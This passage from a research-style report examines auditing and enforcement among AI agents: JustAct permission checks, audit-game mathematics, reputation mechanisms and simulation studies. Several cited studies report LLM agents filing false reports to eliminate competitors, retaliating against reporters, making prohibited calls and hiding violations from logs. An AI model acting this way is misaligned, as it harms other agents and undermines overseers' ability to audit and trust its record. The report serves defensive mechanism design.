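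|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of adding a record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

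Most registered agents were placeholders, and their scores were unreliable. Reviewers used the same field for ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars, so an average of these values was often meaningless. Reviewers could also rate an agent without having dealt with it. An agent's owner and authorised operators were barred from rating it, but an owner could get around this by opening a new wallet.

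A single record could also move an average almost anywhere. To change the average of *n* ratings from *m* to a target *τ*, an attacker needs one rating of

$$v = (n+1)\tau - nm$$

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this attack, but the median agent on each chain still needed only one extra top rating to pass 90. On Base, such a rating cost about 1/259 of the median amount agents had received in payments.

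The designers of ERC-8004 did not intend the raw average as a measure of trust. The specification warns that fake reviewers can distort the average and leaves filtering to other services, but Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-rating systems needed for this did not yet exist. They recommend fixed rating scales, feedback tied to real transactions, and making ratings cost more to influence as the value at stake rises. They also suggest medians, which a few extreme ratings cannot move far. On Base, however, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the feedback, so a median alone would have done little to limit their influence.

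The figures for coordinated reviewers are less certain than the rest, because Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets were first funded by a common source, and a platform or exchange can fund many unrelated people. Repeated scores and templates in the largest groups support the interpretation that these reviewers were coordinated. The study did not establish whether anyone lost money by relying on a false score.

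A reputation based on JustAct actions would avoid some of these faults, because observers can recompute whether each action was permitted. But Dan could still build a record with no violations by taking hundreds of harmless, permitted actions with almost no effort. Observers would learn more by counting only the actions where Dan could have gained by breaking the rules.

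## Auditing actions after the fact

An agent that trusts its peers without checking them relies on someone else to catch violations later. In JustAct, an auditor does this by applying to past actions the same permission test that a careful actor runs before acting. The auditor has to apply the test as of the time of the action, when different agreements may have been in force.

### An audit step by step

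Suppose Amy has read the patient count, and the agents have since adopted a new agreement. An auditor opens the prototype's log and selects Amy's action. The entry contains the actor, the agreement that Amy named and the payload. The auditor then takes four steps:

1. Find the last change to the agreements before Amy acted. It shows that the old agreement was in force, which is the one Amy named and included in the payload.
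2. Confirm that every message in the payload is a real statement, for example by checking the authors' signatures.
3. Run the Slick interpreter on the payload's rules. They do not make `error` true, so the action is valid.
4. List the action's effects. There is only one, which is that Amy reads the patient count. The auditor compares this with the data store's record of what Amy actually read.

The auditor concludes that the action was permitted, and any other auditor with the same log and interpreter will reach the same conclusion. The prototype includes an auditing tool that lists all events on one side of the screen and, for a selected action, shows the actor, the payload, the result of each part of the test and the effects.

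If the auditor skipped the first step and used today's agreements, Amy's action would wrongly fail, like a proof that arrives after a withdrawal. The auditor could also wrongly clear an action Amy took while an agreement was suspended, if that agreement has since come back into force.

The numbered times in the 2025 version of JustAct let an auditor look up the agreement for any past moment, but they do not show when Amy acted. She could act today, cite last month's agreement and claim to have acted then. To rule this out, the auditor needs a record, outside Amy's control, of when she acted. The prototype has one because a single central program handles every event.

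The fourth step mattered more in the 2025 prototype, which let agents read or write any data and just recorded which action they cited. Amy could have cited her permission to read the count while reading the whole patient list, and only an audit would have revealed it. The data store in the 2026 revision blocks such a read.

### What an auditor can infer about the past

An auditor rarely knows exactly which statements existed when an actor acted. Esterhuyse and colleagues show that present knowledge is often enough. Because a stated message stays stated, a message *m* that nobody has stated by now cannot have been a statement earlier:

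$$\neg stated(now, m) \Rightarrow \neg stated(then, m)$$

If Amy's payload contains such a message, the action was prohibited, and the auditor does not need to reconstruct the past to prove it.

However, an action that looks justified in an audit may not have been justified when the agent took it. Suppose Amy reads the count on Monday, using an authorisation that St. Antonius issues only on Tuesday. An auditor who looks on Wednesday finds that every message in the payload is a real statement, although the authorisation was not yet one when Amy acted. Esterhuyse and colleagues suggest that a lenient auditor could assume that the statements came before the action.

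The prototype makes this assumption unnecessary. An agent can act only with messages it already holds, and it can hold only messages that their authors have issued. Every action in the log therefore carried only real statements when the agent took it. The formal model also counts any message in a recorded payload as stated, which makes this result true by definition, but the rule about what agents can hold is what stops Amy from acting on Monday. Organisations that ran separate systems would lose this guarantee. A signature from St. Antonius proves that the hospital issued the authorisation but not when, so the organisations would need something like an independent timestamp.

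It can also be hard to show that no agent has stated a message. An auditor can prove that a statement exists by producing it, but failing to find one proves little, since agents may keep statements private or forget them. In practice, the actor should have to produce the signed messages, and the auditor can treat any unsigned message as never issued.

### From one action to a whole record

Calling Amy well-behaved is a claim about all of her actions, so it needs more evidence than a verdict on one of them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes three results for such claims. One proven violation *contradicts* the claim. The evidence *supports* it only if the auditor knows that the records cover every relevant action and finds that each one followed the policy. In all other cases the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor should name the missing record.

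Zhao illustrates this with an invented company whose AI agent sends documents by email. The claim is that before the agent sent any external email with an attachment in March, a person had approved the recipient and the attachment. The agent, the server that issues approvals and the gateway that delivers the mail each keep their own records.

For one email, all three records match, and the approval came four seconds before delivery. For another, the agent recorded that the user had clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the server's log has no approval. If the log is complete, this email alone contradicts the claim. For a third, the company lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage, so nobody can tell whether an approval existed.

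The server's log must be complete because the violation here consists of something missing, as it does when an authorisation is absent in JustAct. A JustAct audit can settle whether a recorded action was permitted, but it cannot show that Amy is well-behaved unless the log contains all of her actions.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) lists five requirements for a defensible verdict: the action, its context, a checkable policy, a responsible party and protection of the records against tampering. JustAct's payload provides the policy and names the actor. The other requirements depend mostly on how the agents keep their logs.

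### Granting access first and asking for proof later

Replacing prevention with audits is a much older idea than JustAct. *An Audit Logic for Accountability* (Cederquist, Corin and colleagues, 2005) describes a system that grants every request for data and determines only later whether the agent was allowed to have it. An authority may ask for a proof afterwards, whereas Appel and Felten's server requires one before it opens a file. The authority can be a group of ordinary agents instead of a fixed institution.

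Their policies can contain conditions and obligations. In one example, people over 21 may drink alcohol if they pay $10. When Alice drinks a beer, she can log the action together with certified facts about her age and the drink, and a reference to her payment. An auditor then checks three things:

- Alice can prove from the logged facts and obligations that she had permission.
- She has fulfilled and logged every obligation whose deadline has passed.
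- Any other events that her proof relies on really happened, and she was in a position to observe them.

Agents may choose what to log, but they have good reason to log actions that depend on temporary facts. If a policy allows something only between 4:00 and 4:30 p.m., an agent that logged nothing cannot prove later that it acted in time. Cederquist and colleagues show that an agent can pass any audit if it finds a proof before acting, fulfils its obligations and logs what the proof needs. JustAct gives actors a similar assurance. But the audit logic of Cederquist and colleagues can also detect when an agent breaks a promise to pay within a day, while JustAct cannot treat inaction as a violation.

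The two systems also assign blame differently. Suppose Alice tells Bob that he may print her product review, and Bob prints it. Bob's proof can rely on Alice's message because she is responsible for giving that permission. The auditor then asks Alice to prove that she had the right to give it, which she can do by showing that she wrote the review. If she had received the right from Charlie, the audit would move on to him. The audit always ends because there are finitely many actions to examine. In JustAct, Alice's message would be a statement, and issuing a statement is not an action, so only Bob would have to answer for what he did with it.

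The original system could check proofs but left secure logging for later work. Cederquist, Corin, Dekker and colleagues (2007), in *Audit-based compliance control*, added a program that finds proofs. They recommend the approach for settings such as small groups that create and manage documents together.

Etalle and Winsborough (2007), in *A posteriori compliance control*, explain why a system might use audits even where prevention is possible. Preventive mechanisms cope badly with unforeseen situations, and many cannot keep enforcing a policy once data move to another system. St. Antonius has the second problem as soon as Amy copies the patient count to her own computer. Their system is therefore designed to deter misuse. It uses logs to verify that actions were authorised, and it gives data only to users whose systems auditors can inspect and who would be penalised for a violation. They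 see this as a complement to prevention. It includes one preventive check, since someone must decide in advance which users can be audited and punished.

### How many actions to audit

An audit deters a violation only if the actor expects to lose at least as much as it gains. Suppose a violation brings the actor a gain of *g*. An auditor examines a random share *a* of all actions, detects a violation in an audited action with probability *d*, and imposes a penalty *F*. The expected penalty is *adF*, so the auditor deters the violation if

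$$a \times d \times F \geq g \iff a \geq \frac{g}{d \times F}$$

The table shows the required share for *g* = 50 and *d* = 0.9. All amounts in this section are illustrative.

| Penalty *F* | Share of actions to audit |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 5.6% |
| 200 | 27.8% |
| 50 | More than 100% |

A cap on the penalty can therefore greatly increase the amount of auditing needed. If the maximum penalty is 200 instead of 1,000, the auditor has to examine five times as many actions. Below about 56, even auditing every action would not be enough, because audits miss one violation in ten. If the auditor can also take back the gain, the required share falls to 5.3% for a penalty of 1,000 and 22.2% for a penalty of 200.

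The required share also rises with the gain, unless the penalty rises too. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) mentions Chinese fines for unlicensed exports of five to ten times the illegal turnover. If the gain is the whole turnover and *d* is 0.9, auditing 22% of exports is enough for the lower fine and 11% for the higher one, however large the shipment. A proportional penalty would help against a peer that behaves well in small transactions while waiting to cheat in a large one.

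Wrong verdicts weaken deterrence, because an agent that risks punishment for permitted actions has less to lose by breaking the rules. If an auditor wrongly condemns a share *w* of the permitted actions it examines, the condition becomes

$$a \times (d - w) \times F \geq g$$

In Im's study, the strictest language-model judge caught all 11 forbidden changes but rejected 40 of 55 correct conversations. With those error rates and a penalty of 1,000, an auditor would have to examine 18% of actions, compared with 5% if it made no mistakes. Honest agents would lose about 133 per action in undeserved penalties, more than an agent would gain from a violation, so most would probably leave. JustAct's recomputed verdicts avoid this problem if the log is accurate.

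### Why a higher penalty may not reduce violations

So far the auditor has examined a fixed share of actions, but it could instead decide each time whether an audit is worthwhile. Game theorists study this situation as an *inspection game*, in which the actor chooses whether to break the rules and the auditor chooses whether to look, without either knowing the other's choice.

Suppose an audit costs *m* = 9, a violation causes harm of *L* = 200, and an auditor that catches the violation can recover all of that harm. If the actor always broke the rules, the auditor would examine every action. The actor would then stop, the auditor would have no reason to keep paying for audits, and the actor could start again. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

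The actor is indifferent when the expected penalty equals the gain, and the auditor is indifferent when an audit recovers on average exactly what it costs:

$$a \times d \times F = g \qquad \text{and} \qquad q \times d \times L = m$$

Here *q* is the share of actions that are violations. Solving the two equations gives

$$a = \frac{g}{d \times F} \qquad \text{and} \qquad q = \frac{m}{d \times L}$$

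With a penalty of 1,000, the auditor examines 5.6% of actions, and 5% of actions are violations. If the penalty doubles to 2,000, the share of actions examined falls to 2.8%, but violations stay at 5% because the penalty does not appear in the formula for *q*. A higher penalty would discourage the actor if the auditor kept examining the same share of actions, but the auditor responds by examining fewer.

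The auditor does not benefit either. It loses an average of 10 per action in both cases, because the losses from catching fewer violations cancel out its savings on audits. In this game, audits that use fewer resources or detect violations more reliably would reduce violations, but a harsher penalty would not.

This result depends on the auditor gaining nothing from the penalty. If the auditor keeps the fine, catching a violation is worth *L + F* to it, and violations fall to 0.8% with a fine of 1,000 and 0.5% with a fine of 2,000. But an auditor that keeps fines has a reason to condemn innocent agents, so letting it keep them would be safer in JustAct, where others can recompute the verdict.

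### Committing to audits in advance

The auditor can do better by committing to an audit rate that the actor knows. If it announces that it will examine 6% of actions at random and does so, a violation brings the actor an average penalty of 54 and a gain of only 50, so a rational actor complies. The audits cost 0.54 per action, compared with an average loss of 10 without a commitment. A higher penalty now helps the auditor, because with *F* = 2,000 it could get the same effect by examining 3% of actions.

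Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) analyse commitment in *Audit Games*, using an example close to the one in JustAct. A hospital audits employees who might look at patient records without permission. It can inspect only one of several targets, so it chooses the probability of inspecting each, along with a level of punishment. The employee learns these choices and picks the most attractive violation. The hospital therefore works out the best policy for each violation the employee might choose, and adopts the best of these policies. Blocki and colleagues argue that an audit system, like a good cipher, should remain effective when everybody knows how it works.

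Blocki and colleagues also account for the harm punishment can do. High fines can create a fearful workplace and reduce productivity, so the harshest punishment is not always best. Including this harm makes the best policy harder to calculate, because the model multiplies the audit probabilities by the punishment, but they found an efficient method that comes as close to the best policy as desired. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each inspect only certain targets, and allows a different punishment for each target.

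Separate audit rates make sense when some violations are more tempting than others. If an employee gains 10 from reading an ordinary record without permission and 50 from reading a valuable research dataset, and the penalty is 1,000, the hospital must audit 1.1% of accesses to ordinary records and 5.6% of accesses to the dataset. Auditing everything at 5.6% would waste money on the ordinary records.

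Das and colleagues study people who might misreport their circumstances to receive benefits or credit. They assume that applicants with several equally good options choose the one that is worst for the auditor. The auditor therefore has to audit at slightly more than the break-even rate, since at exactly that rate all applicants might cheat. Das and colleagues prove that when the auditor commits to a policy in advance, a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never makes the auditor worse off. Punishing costs the auditor nothing here, so the result differs from the hospital model, where a harsher punishment can cost more than it is worth.

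The commitment is hard to keep. Once every agent complies, each audit lowers the auditor's payoff by 9 and finds nothing, so the auditor has an incentive to stop. JustAct cannot force it to continue, because an auditor that does nothing is still well-behaved. The agents could reduce this incentive by using a public random number, drawn after each action, to choose the sample. Everyone would then know which actions the auditor should have examined, and could repeat some of the audits to check the verdicts.

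### Who bears the penalty

These models assume that whoever decides to break a rule also suffers the penalty, which may not be true of AI agents. If an agent built on a language model is fined, its operator pays, and the language model's behaviour changes only if the operator acts to change it.

Many violations by such agents are also mistakes. In Shang and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 5 made prohibited calls in about 15% of threatening episodes even though it had the policy, and it presumably gained nothing from them. A penalty cannot deter a mistake directly, but it can make prevention worthwhile for the operator. If audits impose an average penalty of 50 per violation, an operator that reduces its agent's violations from 5% to 1% of actions saves 2 per action, and should be willing to pay up to that much per action for a permission gate or a better model. For AI agents, the deterrence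 condition is therefore best understood in terms of the operator's gains and losses.

Some sanctions do apply to the program itself. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) uses simulations of agents that learn from rewards to test a system that traces a violation to the agents responsible, then changes their rewards or corrects their behaviour directly. The system reduced the share of compromised interactions in 96% of the 324 combinations of conditions tested, by a median of 11.9%. When some agents were deliberately disruptive, the system took a median of 71 steps to detect a violation.

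This is evidence that sanctions can change how a learning agent behaves, though the typical improvement was small. The mathematical guarantee is also weak, since it ensures only that the share of compromised interactions will settle below 100%. These agents also learned while running. A language model whose parameters stay fixed during use would not learn from a lower reward in this way, so its operator would have to retrain it, change its instructions or replace it.

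### Replacing a punished agent with a new copy

In JustAct, peers can punish an agent by refusing to cooperate with it. For example, St. Antonius could add the rule `error if actor dan` to the statement that provides its patient list. Dan could then never use that statement in a permitted action. If the agents put the rule into their only agreement, Dan could not take any permitted action.

But if Dan is a program, its operator can start an identical copy under the name `dan2`, which the rule does not cover. The penalty is then only what the operator loses by creating a new identity. If that loss is 20, no amount of auditing can deter a violation that gains 50, even if Dan would have lost 1,000 by being excluded.

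Agents can avoid this by admitting only programs whose operators they know and by naming the operator in the rule. They can also demand a deposit, which the operator loses after a violation. A deposit of 200 would work like the capped penalty in the table and require audits of about 28% of actions. Etalle and Winsborough's rule of giving data only to users who can be penalized serves the same purpose.

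An operator running many copies of an agent can also break the rules many times before the first audit. Suppose 1,000 copies each commit one violation, for a total gain of 50,000. At the break-even rate, auditors catch about 50 of the violations, and the penalties also total 50,000. But if the operator has only 10,000 to lose, it still profits by 40,000. The penalty has to be large enough for everything an operator's agents might do together, so it must be much larger than the penalty needed for a single human employee.

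### Whether the harm can be undone

An audit that finds a violation can still limit the damage if the violation is reversible. For example, St. Antonius can restore a deleted dataset from a backup, but it can't undo the disclosure of its patients' names to Dan.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made reversal central to *GoEX*, a system for running actions that a language model proposes. They argue that people often find it easier to judge an action after seeing its result than to judge the code beforehand. GoEX therefore lets the user undo an action, for example by rolling back a database change or deleting a message the agent posted. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone, so GoEX also limits in advance how much damage an agent can do.

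Undoing works well in this setting because the user looks at every result. Random audits at the break-even rate, with a penalty of 1,000, catch only 5% of violations, so at least 95% of the harm remains even if every violation they catch can be fully undone. Such audits protect the hospital almost entirely by deterring violations. If most violations are mistakes that the penalty does not prevent, the hospital has to audit far more actions or check them beforehand.

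An action also has to be reversed before other agents rely on its result. If SURF writes a wrong dataset and Amy publishes statistics based on it, restoring the old version does not correct the publication.

In JustAct, restoring a dataset means writing data, which is an action and needs a payload like any other. If an administrator has suspended all agreements because of the violation, no well-behaved agent can restore the dataset until the agents adopt an agreement that permits it. It would be sensible to prepare such an agreement before anything goes wrong.

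## Using peers' reports to find violations

An auditor that picks actions at random finds few violations. Suppose agents take 1,000 actions, 50 of which are violations, and an auditor has time to examine 56. About three of its random picks will be violations. If peers instead report 56 suspicious actions and are right about half of them, 28 will be violations. An auditor that misses one violation in ten would then catch about 25, compared with two or three from random picks.

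In the 2025 text on JustAct, Esterhuyse and colleagues propose that agents periodically audit suspicious actions and tell auditors which actions they have observed. They did not test the idea.

Reports save effort only if most of them are honest. Filing one takes little effort and can hurt a competitor. If Dan reported everything SURF did, the auditor might spend all its time on SURF. In JustAct, Dan's false reports could not get SURF convicted, because the auditor would rerun the permission test. No such test exists for some rules, such as one against misleading advertisements. Somebody has to judge each case, so a false report can get an innocent agent punished.

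### Agents that report their competitors

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what language-model agents do with a reporting channel. They built three simulated environments:

- In social media marketing, each agent writes posts to promote a product, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourites. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, forbid deceptive claims and discrimination, among other things.
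- In the chatbot competition, two agents answer the same request, and five simulated users vote for the better answer. The rules come from OpenAI's policies.
- In the fishery, agents share a lake with 3,000 fish, and each may catch up to 100 per round. The stock regrows, but it collapses if the agents catch too many. The rules come from a United Nations code on responsible fishing.

In every round, an agent can report others and give a reason. The only penalty is removal, after which an agent earns nothing. Each simulation had equal numbers of good and bad agents and lasted up to 15 rounds. Ye and Steinhardt repeated each one with eight random seeds.

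The researchers made bad agents in two ways. Some were copies of the model Qwen3-Next-80B fine-tuned on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, all unrelated to marketing, chatbots or fish. Earlier research had shown that such narrow training can make a model misbehave more widely. The matching good agents received the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. The other bad agents were created with prompts. One prompt told the agent to win at all costs, a second also hinted that it could use the enforcement system to eliminate rivals, and a third explicitly told it to use reports for this.

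The fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules in all three environments. In marketing and the chatbot competition, they also filed a much larger share of false reports than the good agents, although nobody had trained them to. Some stated their motives in their written reasoning, for example that the agent they reported had a product competing with theirs. In the fishery, most of their reports were accurate.

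Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to what each agent stands to gain. Removing any competitor frees up votes, even if that competitor broke no rule. In the fishery, agents that overfish reduce everyone else's catch the most, so even a selfish agent has reason to report the real offenders. The prompted agents were less discriminating, and even those told only to win filed many false reports in the fishery, which got most of the agents removed within three rounds.

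When every report led to immediate removal, the fine-tuned agents' false reports made enforcement nearly useless in two of the three environments, marketing and the chatbot competition, where good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. The pattern was the same with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B. Adding competitors did not noticeably change how often agents filed false reports.

### Five ways to handle a report

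Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms for deciding what to do with a report:

- Naive removes every reported agent.
- Checked asks a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to compare the reported agent's last three rounds of actions with the rules. It removes the agent only if the model finds a clear violation. A false report costs its author nothing, so the author can try again in the next round.
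- Backfire works like Checked, but removes the reporter if the model rejects the report.
- RepVote gives more weight to agents whose earlier reports were accurate.
- EscRepVote does the same, but penalises each further false report more heavily than the last.

In RepVote, every agent has a reputation *ρ* between 0 and 1. When one agent reports another, the system adds the reporter's *ρ* to the suspect's suspicion score. The small model checks the suspect only once the score reaches 2/3, a newcomer's reputation. The result raises or lowers the reputation of every agent that contributed to the score, and the score returns to zero.

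The reputation is a Beta estimate with *α* = 2 and *β* = 1. For an agent with *v* valid and *f* false reports, it is

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + f}$$

EscRepVote changes how much false reports count:

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + k(1 + 2 + \dots + f)}$$

With the default penalty factor *k* = 3, the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9.

Take an agent that has filed one valid report and two false ones. RepVote gives it a reputation of

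$$\frac{2 + 1}{3 + 1 + 2} = 0.50$$

and EscRepVote gives it

$$\frac{2 + 1}{3 + 1 + 3(1 + 2)} = \frac{3}{13} \approx 0.23$$

In both cases, one report from this agent no longer triggers a check. Triggering one takes two reports from agents with a reputation of 0.50, or three from agents with 0.23. To get back to a reputation of 2/3, the agent would need three more valid reports under RepVote and 17 more under EscRepVote.

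An agent can hide false reports among accurate ones. Under RepVote, an agent that files its valid reports first can file 100 false reports out of 300 without its reputation dropping below 2/3. If each false report counted three times but the penalty did not escalate, it could file 42. Under EscRepVote, whose penalty escalates, it could file only nine.

Escalation also hurts honest agents, because any steady rate of mistakes eventually drives their reputations towards zero. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time would have a reputation of 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. The simulations were probably too short for this to have much effect, but it could be a serious problem in a system that runs for years.

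One remedy might be to forgive a normal rate of mistakes. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a marketplace where buyers sometimes complain about honest sellers by mistake. Their penalty ignores complaints up to slightly more than the usual rate of mistaken ones. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89% to 96% under five penalties without the allowance. A dishonest seller could try to stay just within the allowance, but language models told to do this lied too much and lost their reputation. The allowance protects the target of a complaint. A similar one for reporters would have to be small, or it would bring back the problem that escalation solves.

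### Which mechanism worked best

The table shows how well each mechanism separated agents that broke a rule from agents that never did. A mechanism that scores 1 does no better than removing agents at random. A mechanism would score 2 if the share of violators it had removed was always twice the share of innocent agents it had removed. The best score in each row is in bold.

| Environment and bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
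|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, abuse hinted | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Marketing, told to abuse | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
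| Chatbots, abuse hinted | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishery, abuse hinted | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to abuse | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

No mechanism ranked first in all 12 settings. EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of them and a close third in the other. In eight settings, it also used less computation for checking than Checked did, because reports from unreliable agents triggered fewer checks.

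Backfire scored best in five of the six settings in which the prompt mentioned abuse, often by a wide margin, but it also had the worst score in the table, 0.72. It removes an agent when its report is rejected as false, so the more false reports bad agents file, the faster it removes them. When bad agents abuse the system less openly, more of the rejected reports come from good agents that made a mistake or whose accurate report the small model wrongly rejected, and Backfire removes these agents too. Among marketers told only to win, by the end it had removed about as many violators as EscRepVote, but roughly twice the share of innocent agents.

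EscRepVote never removes an agent for a false report. The agent only loses influence, and it is removed only if other agents report it for breaking the rules. Removing a bad agent this way is sometimes slower, but an honest mistake does much less harm. An operator that does not know what kind of bad agents to expect would therefore be safer with EscRepVote.

Backfire might do better in JustAct, because honest agents that know which agreements were in force could avoid most mistakes by running the permission test before they report an action.

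Small differences in the table may be due to chance. In a separate test of the penalty factor, Ye and Steinhardt ran EscRepVote with the same settings but four seeds instead of eight. The score changed from 3.93 to 3.13 for chatbots told to win, and from 2.76 to 3.40 for fine-tuned marketers. EscRepVote's consistency across settings is therefore stronger evidence than its lead in any one of them. In the same test, a penalty factor of 3 was best in six of nine settings, and a factor of 1 was never best.

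Language models also did all the judging. gpt-5-mini, which decided which agents had really broken a rule, agreed with a stronger model on 81% to 89% of agents and mostly erred by missing violations, so some of the reports that Ye and Steinhardt counted as false were probably accurate. The much smaller model that checked reports during the simulation would be an obvious target for an agent that wrote posts to fool it, but the experiments did not include such attacks.

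In the simulated populations, half of the agents were good and half were bad. Agents from real organisations would probably vary more, and few might be as hostile as the prompted ones. Removal was the only penalty, although Ye and Steinhardt suggest that suspensions or limits on how often an agent can act would suit uncertain cases better. Agents also could not return under a new name. In an open system, an agent with a reputation of 0.23 could raise it to 0.67 by doing so.

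### When agents do not report

Penalties for false reports can discourage true ones too. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market in which 18 agents built on DeepSeek-V3 traded goods and could cheat by taking goods without delivering their own. In one version, a victim could pay a fee of 1 to complain to a court. A successful complaint brought 3 in compensation, and a false one cost a further 2. Complaining therefore led to a net gain of 2 or a net loss of 3, so it was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 60%.

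Real victims rarely complained to the court, even though it decided cases from a public record of trades and so should have given them a good chance of winning. Honest agents in the market with the court earned a total of 852 on average, compared with 1,209 in a market with no formal mechanism and 1,556 in one where a neutral mediator could carry out trades so that neither side could cheat. But the court's market was already well behind in the first 50 rounds, before Ng and Shen added any agents programmed to cheat. Each mechanism was run only once, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

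The worst result, 685, came from letting agents punish each other directly. An agent could spend 1 to make another lose 3, but each had reason to leave the punishing to others. Some models also seem reluctant to punish at all. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), agents contributed to a shared fund and then paid to reward or punish each other. The nine model versions tested punished between 0 and 0.88 times for every reward, compared with 1.66 times for people in a similar experiment. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

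Agents may also stay silent about violations because they fear retaliation. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which prompts made agents very bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, almost all the agents cheated, and they punished those who had punished cheating.

### When a proven report changes nothing

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) found that agents in a simulated town of ten Grok agents retaliated against those who reported them. The agents could punch, intimidate or rob each other and set fire to buildings, and victims and witnesses could report these crimes. After proven reports, offenders committed 61 crimes against the reporters over ten runs, 25 of them in one run.

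Good evidence made reports more effective. When agents could report from anywhere, a signed record of all actions proved 92% of reports, while witnesses proved 42%. The 42% figure is weak evidence of how reliable AI witnesses are, because Hyland-Wood and colleagues set the chance of proof for each crime from Australian police statistics.

Penalties did not stop the main offender. In one of the studies, Anchor, an agent instructed to create conflict, committed 90% of the crimes. The agents committed 267 and 260 crimes in two versions with penalties, compared with 191 without them. Crimes by the other agents fell from 39 to 18 with witnesses and to 9 with the signed record, so penalties may have influenced agents that were not instructed to seek conflict. In a later study, the median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

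This supports Ye and Steinhardt's choice of removal as a penalty, at least for agents like Anchor, because removal stops an agent whether or not it learns from punishment.

All five of Ye and Steinhardt's mechanisms assume an honest operator. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also tested a host that cheated for its own organisation. It upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents and none of the 42 complaints against its own agents. The other agents kept reporting even though their reports achieved nothing, and none proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation. When every organisation checked the signed record for itself, the same cheating led to no false convictions in ten runs. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind this record, and all the agents used one model, but the result fits the logic of JustAct, where any observer can recompute a verdict.

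## Rules that forbid agents to hide their actions

An observer can recompute the verdict on an action only if it knows that the action took place. In the 2025 text on JustAct, Esterhuyse and colleagues therefore propose two duties for every actor:

1. It must always be ready to prove that its actions are justified.
2. It cannot hide its actions, for example to appear well-behaved.

The first duty puts the burden of proof on the actor. If an auditor asks SURF about an action, SURF has to produce the payload and the signed messages in it.

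JustAct's permission test cannot enforce either duty. Refusing to answer an auditor is inaction, which never counts as a violation. Keeping quiet about an action is a matter of communication, which the test does not cover. The duties therefore have to come from the software around the agents or from contracts between their operators.

### How hidden actions undermine the other checks

Auditors can sample only the actions in the log. Suppose an agent keeps a share *h* of its violations out of it. The expected penalty for a violation shrinks accordingly, and audits deter the agent only if

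$$a \times d \times (1 - h) \times F \geq g$$

With a gain of 50 per violation, a penalty of 1,000 and audits that detect 90% of violations, auditors have to examine 5.6% of actions to make violations unprofitable if the log is complete. If the agent hides four out of five violations, they have to examine 27.8%. If it hides more than about 94%, violations remain profitable even when auditors examine every entry in the log.

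Hiding violations also makes an agent's record look better than it is. Suppose SURF takes 220 actions, 20 of them prohibited, and shows the hospital only the 200 permitted ones. With a uniform prior, the hospital would estimate the chance of a violation at 0.5%, whereas the full record would give 9.5%. At the checking costs used earlier, it would then trust SURF with up to 425 at stake, although it should start checking at 22.

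Demanding proof does not solve the problem either. St. Antonius can ask SURF for the action that produced the filtered patient list, and the proof may be correct. But SURF may also have copied the full list for Dan in a second action, which the first payload would not reveal.

### What agents may keep to themselves

The second duty covers actions but not policy statements, which JustAct allows agents to withhold. For example, St. Antonius may send its consent statement to SURF but not to Bob. Withholding a statement can prevent Bob from acting, because he cannot put a statement he does not have into a payload, but it cannot make a prohibited action pass the permission test. Hiding an action is more harmful because it leaves auditors with nothing to test.

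Agents may withhold a statement only until somebody acts on it, because whoever acts on it must be ready to show it to an auditor. The hospital should therefore settle who may audit SURF before sending the statement.

Agents may also forget statements to save storage. Esterhuyse and colleagues note that agents stay well-behaved when they forget statements that are not part of their own earlier payloads. However, an actor that deletes an authorisation it relied on may be unable to prove that it acted correctly, even if it did.

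### Linking each data access to an action

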